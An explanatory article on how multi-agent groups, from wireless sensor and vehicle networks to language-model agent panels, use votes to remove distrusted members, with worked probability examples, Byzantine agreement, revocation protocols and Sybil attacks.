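# Group rules, infiltrators and votes to remove distrusted agents in multi-agent systems

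## How a group sets rules, judges members and votes them out

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share a task or an environment. An agent is a program, or sometimes a person, that acts on its own. Many of these groups have no supervisor who could watch every member, so the members keep order among themselves. They hold norms, which are rules that members expect one another to follow and are prepared to enforce. Sanctions, the penalties for breaking a norm, range from a warning to removal from the group.

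Rules are difficult to enforce when a member only pretends to accept them. Such a member, called an infiltrator, hides aims opposed to the group's. Someone may have planted it, an attacker may have taken over a previously honest member, or the designers of a game or experiment may have assigned it the role. The common remedy is a removal vote, in which the group decides whether to end or suspend a member's participation. Athenian citizens voted people into exile, radios in wireless networks can vote to cut off a radio that seems compromised, and researchers now watch language-model agents (agents controlled by a large language model that can call tools and send messages) vote on one another in games and simulated towns. In all these cases, the voters don't know for certain who is guilty, and some may be guilty themselves. A small example can show how a few quantities determine how often the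 vote removes the right member.

### The five parts of a removal scheme

Suppose ten software agents buy parts for a factory. Each can place orders and records its actions in a log that the others can read. Three secretly steer orders to one supplier at inflated prices.

The team first needs a rule that its members can check one another against. "Buy honestly" is too vague to judge, so the rule might be "Accept the cheapest quote that meets the specification, and log every quote." Members then need evidence, which is whatever one can observe of another, such as log entries or a quote that a supplier happened to send to two agents. This evidence tends to be patchy, since agent 4 may have worked beside agent 7 for weeks and never dealt with agent 9.

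The group must decide who may accuse, who may vote, how many votes are needed, and who counts them. A successful vote triggers the sanction, such as a lower spending limit or the loss of all ordering rights. Someone must also control who may join or return, because the vote achieves very little if an expelled agent can register again, perhaps as several new agents (Sybil identities, or many accounts run by one party).

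*Effect of Intrusion Detection on Reliability of Mission-Oriented Mobile Group Systems* (Cho, Chen and Feng, 2010) analyses a design with all five parts, for mobile radio groups such as military or rescue teams working without a base station. The group's rule is the communication protocol. Each radio gathers evidence on its neighbours using detection software with known error rates. When a radio is due for evaluation, each nearby radio computes a hash (a scrambled number) from its identifier and location, and the one with the smallest hash becomes coordinator. The coordinator picks the voters at random, so an attacker has no fixed target to corrupt in advance. Each voter sends an authenticated vote to the entire group so that every member can count the votes, and a majority against the radio expels it. The group then generates a new shared encryption key without the expelled radio.

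A newcomer to one of these groups must prove its identity by answering a challenge that only the holder of the right private key can answer. Cho and colleagues assume that nobody revokes a radio's public key during the mission, so an expelled radio could still pass this check, and the group would have to keep a separate record of the expulsion.

### False removal, missed removal and the threshold

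A vote can go wrong by expelling an innocent member (a false removal) or by leaving an infiltrator in place (a missed removal). Making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, and a short calculation gives the size of this tradeoff.

Suppose a group has *n* members, *m* of whom are infiltrators, and removes any member who receives at least a threshold of *q* votes. Each honest member suspects an infiltrator with probability *h* and another honest member with probability *f*, and votes to remove those it suspects. Infiltrators always vote against honest members and never against each other. Bin(*k*, *p*) is the number of successes in *k* independent tries that each succeed with probability *p*.

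Against a guilty target, only the *n* − *m* honest members will vote, so

P(guilty member removed) = P(Bin(*n* − *m*, *h*) ≥ *q*).

Against an innocent target the infiltrators supply *m* votes at once. The target does not vote against itself, which leaves *n* − *m* − 1 honest members, and only *q* − *m* of them have to be mistaken:

P(innocent member removed) = P(Bin(*n* − *m* − 1, *f*) ≥ *q* − *m*).

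For the purchasing team, *n* is 10 and *m* is 3. Suppose an honest agent recognises a guilty colleague 80% of the time (*h* = 0.8) and wrongly suspects an innocent one 10% of the time (*f* = 0.1).

| Votes needed (*q*) | Guilty member removed | Guilty member missed | Innocent member removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.0013 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

A threshold of seven votes in ten matches the 70 per cent rule of Emergence World, a simulated town of language-model agents. In the purchasing team, this threshold makes false removals very rare, but all seven honest agents must suspect the same infiltrator at the same time to remove it, and four times in five at least one of them does not. Lowering the threshold to five votes catches infiltrators four times as often but multiplies false removals by about ninety.

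The infiltrators' votes account for much of that second figure. If the infiltrators had abstained, five votes against an innocent agent would have required five of the six other honest agents to vote wrongly, a chance of roughly one in 18,000. With three hostile votes already cast, only two honest agents need to vote wrongly, and the chance is about one in nine.

The formulas imply two limits on the threshold. Once *m* reaches *q*, the infiltrators can expel innocent members without any mistaken votes from honest ones. Once *n* − *m* falls below *q*, the honest members cannot expel an infiltrator even if they are all certain. The threshold must therefore satisfy *m* < *q* ≤ *n* − *m*, which is possible only if the infiltrators make up less than half the group. The purchasing team can choose any threshold from four to seven, although at four an innocent member would be expelled in 47 per cent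 of votes.

Some groups ask only a few members to vote. *Reliability of Autonomous Internet of Things Systems With Intrusion Detection* (Wang, Chen and Al-Hamadi, 2020) gives a fuller version of the calculation for networked devices, in which a panel drawn at random from the target's neighbours decides by majority. The calculation sums over the possible mixes of honest and dishonest voters on the panel. For the purchasing team with a panel of five, the same method gives a 0.75 probability of removing a guilty target and a 0.27 probability of removing an innocent one. Both figures are worse than when the whole team votes with a threshold of five, partly because all three infiltrators land on the panel in about one draw in eight and then have a majority without any honest member voting wrongly.

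Errors also accumulate over repeated votes. If the purchasing team voted on every member once a week with a threshold of six votes, it would expel an innocent member about once every nine weeks while at full size. After one false removal, all six remaining honest agents must agree to expel an infiltrator, so the chance of catching a given one drops from 0.58 to 0.26. After two, the honest agents can no longer reach six votes. A threshold set as a share of current membership would reduce this problem because it falls as the group shrinks.

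Cho and colleagues found a similar effect, contrary to what they call the common belief that detection should run as often as possible. In their model, a group fails when a compromised radio obtains data, or when more than a third of the members are compromised and undetected. When votes were very frequent, spacing them further apart lengthened the group's expected life, because false alarms expelled fewer honest radios. Past an optimum, longer gaps shortened it, because compromised radios stayed long enough to do damage. Larger panels helped, at least where enough radios were nearby to fill them.

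All of this assumes that infiltrators always vote dishonestly. That is the worst case for a single vote, but it carries some risk for the infiltrators, since a record of votes against innocent members is evidence against them. Wang and colleagues try to turn that risk into a deterrent. A central system audits a share *P* of the votes, determines whether the target was guilty, and punishes every voter who was on the wrong side. Each device starts with a "life quota" of 1 and loses β for each wrong vote that an audit catches. The system expels a device when its quota reaches zero, so with β = 1/3 it expels a device after the third wrong vote caught by an audit.

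If an unaudited dishonest vote gains an agent 1 and an audited one loses it β, dishonesty has no expected benefit when *P*β ≥ 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability that a vote is audited. The system must therefore audit at least 1/(1 + β) of the votes. That is half of them if one offence is enough for removal (β = 1) and three quarters if removal takes three (β = 1/3).

This requires a great deal of auditing. A reliable audit could replace the vote altogether if it took little work, but Wang and colleagues are clear that it takes a lot, because the auditor may have to question every device that ever dealt with the target. Their payoffs also assume that a member voting in good faith always agrees with the audit. An honest purchasing agent misjudges one innocent in ten and one infiltrator in five, so under the harshest setting the team would soon lose honest agents to the audits as well.

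### When the members judge alike

The table depends heavily on the word "independent" in the definition of Bin, which means that one agent's mistake about a target doesn't make the next agent's mistake more likely. That assumption may be reasonable for agents with different evidence and different ways of judging it, but it is much less reasonable for language-model agents that read the same log.

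Suppose the honest members are copies of one model that always judge alike, so either all of them suspect a target or none does. The team then removes a guilty member with probability 0.8 and an innocent one with probability 0.1, whether the threshold is five, six or seven votes. When honest members judged independently, seven votes against an innocent member required four of them to make separate one-in-ten mistakes about the same colleague, which seldom happens. When they judge alike, one mistake produces all six honest votes, so raising the threshold no longer protects innocent members. Even with a threshold of nine, an innocent member would still face a one-in-ten chance of removal, while the seven honest agents could no longer expel anyone guilty.

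Copies that share a judgement do better than independent judges when removal requires seven votes, catching 0.8 of infiltrators against 0.21. But they lose the benefit of voting again, because copies that overlook an infiltrator this week will probably overlook it next week. With independent judges who reassess each member every week and a threshold of six votes, an infiltrator would survive five weekly votes only about once in 74 attempts. An infiltrator that learns what one copy misses can also use that to evade the others.

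Copies of one model can give almost identical answers. Majority voting can remove random variation between runs, but not a mistake that recurs in every run. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) sent Gemini 3.5 Flash the same request twelve times for each of 30 items and got twelve identical answers every time, so a vote among them could not change anything. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had language models predict how individual American voters had voted, and found that repeated queries did not reduce the models' errors about particular groups of voters.

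*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with and without a written chain of reasoning on about 75,000 samples. The models were wrong less often with reasoning, but their remaining wrong answers were more alike.

Using different models as judges helps, but by less than their number suggests. The usual argument for a panel relies on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority becomes more accurate with every added voter and approaches certainty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the independence assumption with nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right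 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with a theoretical 99.99 per cent.

A formula from survey statistics turns such figures into a number of "effective" votes:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always err together. Kohli's panel had a ρ of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. However many similar models one adds, the figure cannot pass 1/ρ, here about 2.6. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, either. Human annotators were not fully independent on these questions, but Kohli's corresponding figures for them, between 4.0 and 5.8, were a good deal higher.

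Other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels and found that they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found 3.5 for ten judges built from five small open models. They also tested three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These were right far more often, 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found that errors were correlated across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes.

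It is less clear how much a group gains by drawing its members from different companies. SynthAVE reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and Kim and colleagues also found more shared error within a company. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier models from one provider and from several. Mixing strong and weak models did help in their tests, where adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The three strongest models alone still had a slightly more accurate majority (93.3 per cent against 91.5), so a group that diversifies for independence may lose some accuracy.

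None of these experiments had models vote on expelling a colleague, and correlations measured on test questions may not carry over to accusations, but they do suggest a range to try. Suppose that in a fraction ρ of cases the honest purchasing agents all share one judgement, and otherwise they judge independently. At a threshold of seven, the chance of expelling an innocent agent rises from 0.0013 to about 0.02 when ρ is 0.2, and to 0.04 when ρ is 0.39. Even fairly modest correlation therefore removes most of the protection the high threshold was meant to provide. The exact numbers depend on the pattern of shared error as well as its average. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors cluster in one subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable.

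Groups that make the same errors can also wrongly reject the same party one after another. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. With language models, the share was about 20 per cent. They call this systemic exclusion. An innocent agent expelled by one team might similarly be rejected by the next.

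### Agreeing on who said what

So far we have assumed that every member sees the same votes, but this may not hold if votes are sent as private messages. An infiltrator can tell agent 1 that it votes to expel agent 5 and tell agent 2 that it votes to keep agent 5. If the count is close, the team can split even when every honest member follows the rules, because some will find the threshold met and cut agent 5 off while the rest keep working with it.

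A Byzantine member is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals, some of them traitors, who are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. To hold a vote, each member takes a turn as commander and sends its ballot as the order.

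They show that when messages are unsigned, so a liar can claim to have heard anything, a group with *m* liars needs at least 3*m* + 1 members. A group of three with one liar therefore fails, and the messages one honest member receives show why. Suppose the members are A, B and C, and A announces its vote.

Suppose A is honest and tells B and C "expel", but C lies and tells B that A said "keep". B has heard "expel" from A and "keep" from C. Since A is honest, B has to choose "expel".

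Now suppose A is the liar. It tells B "expel" and C "keep", and B and C truthfully tell each other what they heard. B has again heard "expel" from A and "keep" from C. It cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one, so it must again record "expel". C has heard "keep" from A and "expel" from B, so by the same reasoning it must record "keep", and the two honest members end up with different records of the same vote.

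Lamport and colleagues warn the reader to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, and refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof. They derive the general bound from the three-member case by contradiction. If some method let 3*m* members cope with *m* liars, three members could each simulate a third of that group. One liar among the three would control at most *m* simulated members, so the method would let three members cope with one liar, which the three-member case rules out.

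Adding a fourth member lets the group agree despite one liar. A sends its vote to B, C and D, each passes what it received to the other two, and each takes the majority of its three values. If A is honest and D lies, B still has two true copies and one false one. If A is the liar, B, C and D honestly pass on what they received, so all three have the same values and reach the same result.

The purchasing team has ten members, three of them liars, which is exactly the minimum of 3*m* + 1. If it expels one innocent member, three of the remaining nine are liars, and unsigned messages can no longer guarantee a common count. Even with all ten members, the method in the paper takes 3,609 messages to settle a single member's ballot, because members relay what they heard about what others heard.

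Lamport and colleagues show that when messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal members can reach agreement however many liars there are, provided that messages arrive and members can detect when one is missing. For the purchasing team, the only remaining limits are those from the vote count, *m* < *q* ≤ *n* − *m*. Cho and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both still treat a group as lost when about one third of its members are compromised, which is cautious for Cho's radios because their votes are authenticated.

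Even when members agree on which ballots were cast, a signed false accusation still counts as a vote. But signatures give the group one kind of evidence that needs no judgement. If a member signs "expel" to one colleague and "keep" to another, any member who sees both ballots can prove the lie to the rest, because only the signer could have produced them. For that offence, *h* is therefore 1 and *f* is 0.

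## Wireless networks that revoke members by vote

Signatures show who cast which ballot, but they take more computation and energy than the smallest radio devices have available. A sensor network may contain thousands of these devices, scattered over an area to take measurements and relay one another's messages. Someone who captures one can read the secret keys in its memory and use them to inject false readings. A base station, a trusted computer in radio contact with the sensors, could order the others to cut it off, but the captured sensor would keep working until the base station learned of the problem and its order reached the other sensors. A sensor's neighbours are often the first to notice misbehaviour, so researchers looked for ways to let them revoke it themselves. The other sensors revoke it by erasing the keys they share with it, which stops it from communicating with them.

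### Votes loaded before deployment

*On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Gligor and colleagues, 2005) describes a scheme for revoking sensors by vote, an improved version of one from 2003. Before deployment, the owner gives each sensor a set of keys, each shared with one other randomly chosen sensor. If sensor B shares keys with 200 of the 10,000 sensors in a network, only those 200, B's participants, carry votes against B.

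Each vote is a piece of a secret. The owner picks a random polynomial for B and gives every participant one point on its curve. If the threshold is three votes, the curve is a parabola, which any three points determine. To vote against B, a participant broadcasts its point to the neighbourhood. Any participant that hears three points can work out the curve and broadcast a hash of it to the whole network. All of B's participants already hold a hash of that hash, so even those too far away to hear the votes can check the announcement before they erase their keys. Nobody can announce a removal on two votes, because two points are not enough to compute the curve.

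An attacker could try to disrupt the count with invented votes, so each vote comes with a short list of hashes from a Merkle tree. The receiving sensor combines the vote with these hashes step by step. A genuine vote always produces the same final number, which the sensor has stored since before deployment, so that one number is enough to check any of 200 votes.

Capturing a sensor would still give the attacker up to 200 genuine votes against sensors all over the network. To prevent this, the owner encrypts each vote and stores the key that unlocks it, known as a mask, on the sensor the vote targets. Sensor B sends sensor A the mask for A's vote against B only when the two set up a direct radio link. If B doesn't send it, A drops the link, and the base station removes sensors that have too few links. A captured sensor can therefore vote only against its own neighbours.

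With these masks, *c* captured sensors can expel at most *c* × *d* / *t* innocent ones, where *d* is the largest number of neighbours a sensor may have and *t* is the threshold. If *d* is 20 and *t* is five, that is at most four innocent sensors for each captured one, compared with 40 without masks. Chan and colleagues guarantee only that at least *t* sensors agreed to a removal. They do not try to prevent every removal of an innocent sensor, since five captured sensors accusing an innocent one look the same as five honest sensors accusing a captured one.

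The limits on the threshold from the purchasing example apply here to each neighbourhood rather than to the whole network, so an attacker with a tiny share of all the sensors can still gather *t* of them in one neighbourhood. The 2003 version kept *t* at five or below for networks of up to 10,000 sensors, so that few sensors would lack enough neighbours to vote them out. An attacker that knows the threshold can still avoid removal by misbehaving in front of no more than *t* − 1 neighbours.

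Votes in the 2003 version also never expired. Chan and colleagues point out that if each sensor wrongly accused a neighbour once a month, and three votes were enough for removal, the average innocent sensor would be removed in less than three months. Their version divides voting into sessions, each with a different polynomial. The first vote against B starts a timer on each participant nearby. If too few votes arrive before the timer runs out, the session fails and its votes become useless, because points from different polynomials cannot be combined. Since a vote cast near the end of a session might arrive too late, each accuser votes again in the following session.

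Suppose an accusation remains valid for two hours across both sessions. If false votes arrive independently at a rate of one a month, the chance that two more arrive within those two hours is about four in a million.

But a sensor can run out of sessions. In the paper's example, each sensor has six and every accuser votes in two, so three isolated false accusations would use them all. B's participants then stop communicating with B until the base station supplies more. At one false accusation a month, an innocent sensor would still drop out after about three months, though this time only temporarily. Chan and colleagues assume that mistakes are rarer than this. They also have the base station expel any sensor that repeatedly opens sessions that fail, so the scheme still partly depends on a central authority.

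Some of their other assumptions are harder to meet. The sensors must stay in place, the attacker must not be able to jam or delay messages between honest sensors, and a separate mechanism must catch copies of captured sensors. Sensors may also accuse only over events that the entire neighbourhood can observe, such as repeated spurious transmissions or a long silence. This makes it likely that enough honest sensors will vote together, but one misleading event can also produce several false votes at once. The figure of four in a million is therefore probably too optimistic, because it was calculated as if mistakes were independent.

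### Cars that ignore a neighbour

In the vehicle networks that researchers began planning in the 2000s, each car would broadcast its position and warn others of accidents or traffic jams. A car's neighbours change too quickly for anyone to load votes in advance, but cars have enough computing power to sign their messages. A central authority would issue each car a certificate and could later revoke it. However, a car might drive for a long time before it passed a roadside station with the latest list of revoked certificates. In the meantime, a false report about an accident's location could prevent other cars from braking in time.

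Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2007) proposed a protocol to cover this gap, LEAVE (Local Eviction of Attackers by Voting Evaluators), in *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks*. Each car checks incoming messages against its own sensors and other cars' reports. For example, a car moving at full speed through the location of a reported traffic jam treats the message as false and broadcasts a signed accusation against the sender. Cars that have not yet met the accused can then add up the accusations they receive.

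An accusation has less weight if others have accused the accuser. Suppose that *A_i* cars have accused car *i*, out of *P_i* neighbours that the car doing the counting has come across. The weight of car *i*'s accusations is

ω_i = 1 − *A_i* / *P_i*.

The "eviction quotient" of a suspect *j* is the sum of its accusers' weights, divided by the number of its neighbours:

*Q_j* = (sum of ω_i over all cars *i* that accuse *j*) / *P_j*.

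If the quotient passes a threshold, typically 0.5, the car ignores the suspect and tells others to do the same. Suppose that six of a suspect's ten neighbours accuse it. Five of the accusers have clean records, but the sixth has been accused by four of its own ten neighbours, so its accusation counts as 0.6. The quotient is (5 + 0.6)/10 = 0.56, which passes the threshold. The car counts only neighbours within radio range of both itself and the suspect, so that a car too far away to observe the suspect does not count as a vote in its favour.

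Raya and colleagues tested the protocol in a network simulator on a freeway, on city streets and on a mix of the two, averaging over 50 runs with one attacker each. They measured the share of cars that had collected enough accusations to ignore the attacker before its first false message reached them. On the city and mixed roads, this share was low in very thin traffic, where warnings could not pass reliably from car to car, but it settled between 80 and 90 per cent as traffic became denser. In dense traffic, the remaining cars began ignoring the attacker in less than two seconds. That is fast enough to be useful, since two cars passing in opposite directions at 100 km/h are in range for about 11 seconds. On the freeway, results became slightly worse at the highest densities, perhaps because more messages collided.

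The simulations left out the time a car takes to detect a false message. They also had only one attacker, so they didn't test what happens when several attackers accuse innocent cars together. Raya and colleagues rely on the formula for that case. If a fraction *x* of the neighbourhood are attackers who accuse every honest car, and no honest car accuses them back, the quotient against an honest car is *x*, so the attackers need more than half the neighbourhood. If the honest cars accuse all the attackers in return, the attackers' accusations lose weight and the quotient falls to *x*², so they need about 71 per cent.

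However, the same weighting applies to honest accusers. When each side accuses every member of the other, an honest car's accusation has a weight of 1 − *x*, and the quotient against an attacker is (1 − *x*)².

| Attackers' share of the neighbourhood | Quotient against an honest car | Quotient against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
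| 75% | 0.56 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the honest cars can evict attackers only while attackers make up less than about 29 per cent of the neighbourhood. Between about 29 and 71 per cent, neither side can evict anyone. The honest majority that Raya and colleagues assume therefore protects innocent cars but cannot always remove attackers who accuse everybody else.

A mistaken eviction does relatively little harm under LEAVE, because it lasts only while the cars are near each other. The cars pass their evidence to the central authority, which alone can revoke a certificate. Raya and colleagues thought a small group of cars should not have that power. If the authority decides to revoke a car, it first orders a tamper-resistant chip inside the car to erase its keys. If the chip doesn't confirm, the authority broadcasts a compressed list of revoked certificates. The list matches every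 revoked car but sometimes an innocent one too, so the central process also has a small rate of false removal. Papadimitratos, Mezzour and Hubaux studied how to spread revocation lists through a sparse set of roadside stations with limited bandwidth.

### Renewing membership instead of ending it

Preloaded votes take up a lot of memory. In the example with 200 participants and six sessions, each sensor would store 1,200 votes and up to 9,600 hashes to authenticate them. Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007) argue in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* that making members renew their place at regular intervals is more efficient. The owner splits a member's access token for each period into shares and gives one to each of *v* voters. The member must collect at least *k* shares to rebuild the token and show it to its neighbours. A neighbour votes against the member by deleting its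 shares. Once fewer than *k* are left, the member can't return even if the attacker later captures all the neighbours.

A member that needs approval from *k* of its *v* voters loses its place when *v* − *k* + 1 of them refuse. With nine voters and five required approvals, five refusals remove it. If every message arrives, the chances of error are the same as in an ordinary removal vote that requires five accusations. However, the member that wants to stay has to collect the approvals, and a missing message counts against it. If one approval in ten is lost, a member whose nine voters all support it will get fewer than the five approvals it needs less than once in a thousand rounds. If it needs eight, it will fall short in about 23 per cent of rounds.

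Moore and colleagues also propose a lighter version in which each device periodically broadcasts a "buddy list" of the neighbours it trusts. The device authenticates the list with a key that it reveals only in the next period, which avoids both digital signatures and preloaded votes. Devices need not share a threshold for dropping a neighbour. A cautious device can drop one as soon as one other device leaves it off the list, while a more tolerant device can keep dealing with any neighbour that two others still support. Moore and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two policies might work well in normal times and acceptably under attack. Because thresholds can differ, a distrusted member may lose some contacts and keep others, whereas Chan and colleagues require a removal to take effect everywhere.

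### Giving up one's own place to expel another

An infiltrator has reason to make false accusations in a vote because it loses little by doing so. In *Suicide for the Common Good*, Clulow and Moore propose letting any member expel another on its own, provided that the accuser leaves as well. When node A detects that node M is misbehaving, it broadcasts a signed note naming both. The other nodes check the signature and revoke both A and M. They do not have to wait for a vote, and the scheme works even if the nodes are moving.

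Under this rule, an infiltrator can expel only one innocent member, and the attacker loses that infiltrator. In the earlier example, ten captured sensors could vote out up to 40 innocent ones, but with suicide notes they could remove only ten.

The price deters an attacker only if the infiltrator is worth keeping. Clulow and Moore require the attacker's benefit from removing an innocent node, *b*, to be less than the value of having a malicious node inside the network, *w*. But if the attacker can replace a lost node at a cost of *r*, it gives up only the smaller of *w* and *r*. A false accusation then pays whenever

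*b* > min(*w*, *r*).

Suppose that *b* is 4 and *w* is 10. An attacker that cannot replace its node loses 6 by making a false accusation. If it can replace the node at a loss of 1, it gains 3 each time and can repeat the attack until no honest members are left. Clulow and Moore therefore assume that other defences prevent an attacker from creating Sybil identities. They also note that a tiny sensor must not be able to remove a base station, and suggest requiring more than one sacrifice when the target is worth more than the accuser.

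Honest nodes also lose their own membership when they remove another node. A network with 90 honest nodes and ten infiltrators would therefore have 80 honest nodes left after removing all ten, assuming no mistakes. If two nodes detect the same attacker, both may sacrifice themselves when one would be enough. To prevent this, Clulow and Moore suggest that each node wait a random time before acting, or first broadcast an offer to sacrifice itself, with the earliest offer accepted.

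Mistakes are more serious with suicide revocation, because a single accuser is enough. If the honest purchasing agents acted on every suspicion, they would expel a given innocent colleague 47 per cent of the time, as often as with a threshold of four votes, and each such accusation would remove two innocent members from the team. Suicide revocation therefore needs much more reliable detection than a vote. Clulow and Moore list a low chance of good nodes accusing each other among their conditions. An accuser with proof that anyone can check, such as two contradictory signed ballots, has no reason to sacrifice itself.

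A milder penalty may be enough. *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) compares LEAVE with Stinger, a protocol in which a car can exclude a misbehaving neighbour by agreeing to limit its own participation. In the paper's simulations, Stinger coped better than LEAVE as traffic became denser. The paper also outlines a combination of the two.

### Why each car would rather let others vote

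Clulow and Moore also assume that honest nodes put the network's interest ahead of their own. Someone who owns every sensor on a battlefield can program them to do so. The assumption is harder to justify when the members have different owners, since even an ordinary vote uses a little energy and radio time. Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) modelled this problem as a game in which a member that has detected an attacker can abstain, vote, or sacrifice itself. They looked for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing its plan at any point in the game, given the others' plans.

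A small example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Five cars have detected an attacker, and three votes or one self-sacrifice will remove it. A car loses 1 by voting and 10 by sacrificing itself. If the attacker stays, each car loses 4. The table gives one car's total loss, depending on what the other four do.

| Other cars that vote | Cost of abstaining | Cost of voting | Cost of self-sacrifice |
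|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

A car does best when three others vote and it abstains. Voting benefits a car only if exactly two others vote. If every car expects the others to abstain, none has a reason to vote, and the group loses 20. Three votes would reduce the group's loss to 3. A single sacrifice would reduce it to 10, but the car that made it would lose 10 to avoid losing 4.

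Now suppose the cars decide one after another and can see the earlier choices. The fifth car will vote if there are already two votes, because losing 1 is better than losing 4. Knowing this, the fourth will vote if there is already one vote, and the third will vote if there are none. The first two cars can therefore abstain and leave the last three to remove the attacker. But the removal then depends on the fifth car's vote. If that car drives out of range before its turn, only two possible voters remain, neither has a reason to vote, and the attacker stays.

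A more dangerous attacker can make the outcome more wasteful. If each car would lose 12 instead of 4 when the attacker stays, the fifth and last car would rather sacrifice itself. The fourth car can then abstain even if there is already one vote, and by the same reasoning so can all the cars before it. Nobody votes, and the last car loses 10 to remove an attacker that three votes could have removed for a total loss of 3.

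Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues add incentives to this kind of game in *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, and claim that these can guarantee the removal of malicious nodes even when those nodes collude. In the five-car case, paying each voter more than 1 after a successful removal would give the early cars a reason to vote. But this would also reward cars for joining a false accusation that looked likely to succeed. To avoid that, the payment would have to depend on whether the target was guilty, which would require the kind of costly audits that Wang and colleagues needed for their devices.

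Later work also considers how a network should replace the credentials it revokes. *Revocation and update of trust in autonomous delay tolerant networks* covers mobile networks whose members are often out of contact. It proposes that members use mutual friends to decide whether to trust a new key. The paper reports that the scheme spread credentials 35 per cent faster and slowed spoofed ones by 50 per cent, but it still calls revocation and replacement under attack an open problem.

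## Open networks, where an expelled agent can return under a new name

The removal schemes for sensors and cars depended on someone who issued identities. The sensors' owner loaded their keys before deployment, and a central authority issued each car's certificate, so a revoked member could not simply rejoin under a new name. Many file-sharing networks, online markets and discussion forums have no such authority. Anyone can join by picking a name, so an expelled member can return right away under a new one, or under several at once.

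In the purchasing team, a removal threshold works only if it is higher than the number of votes the infiltrators hold and no higher than seven, the number of honest votes. If the three infiltrators register four more accounts, they hold seven votes and no threshold works.

### Why a group of strangers cannot count its members

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes entities, the people or machines that act, from identities, the names they appear under. In a Sybil attack, one entity uses several identities. Douceur argues that without a central authority, two strangers can prove they are separate entities only by doing something that one entity could not do alone.

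A group could send each newcomer a random number and a short deadline. The newcomer must find digits to add to the number so that the hash of the whole string ends in a certain number of zeros. This takes the newcomer many guesses, but the group can check the answer with one calculation.

This test limits false identities only in proportion to computing power. If the weakest honest member can barely solve one puzzle before the deadline, an attacker with 50 times the power can solve 50 and pass as 50 members. The group must also test all newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can solve one puzzle, gain admission and use the same computer for the next, adding identities without limit. A test of storage space avoids this problem because the group can keep asking to see parts of the data it told each member to store. However, honest members must give up most of their storage to the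 test.

A group could instead accept any newcomer whom enough existing members, say three, vouch for. Three infiltrators can then vouch for as many invented members as they like. A single attacker with four times the resources of the weakest member can do the same, because it can pass the entry test enough times to create the three members it needs.

Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit differences in timing. If 100 honest members test newcomers at different times and a newcomer needs five vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five and get 20 identities accepted. A group that can tolerate a third of its identities being hostile can then tolerate only one hostile entity in 60.

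Douceur concludes that a large network without an authority would need every member to have nearly equal resources and everyone to carry out tests at the same time. If the network relied on members vouching for one another, it would also have to require vouches from more members than there are attackers. He considers these conditions unrealistic. He also warns that some networks rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, one storage system based its members' identities partly on their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses.

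*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that a certifying authority issues each entity only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check this by hand or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

### What honest newcomers pay

A group can let agents take new names for free but make those names less valuable. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated what a group loses by doing this. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round, and each can cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done. After each round, a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them.

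If names are permanent, members can keep almost everybody honest by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round. If members can change names freely, a member can cheat, gain 1, and return as a newcomer with whom everyone cooperates. The members could threaten to cheat forever after a single offence, but then one malicious member, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end all cooperation.

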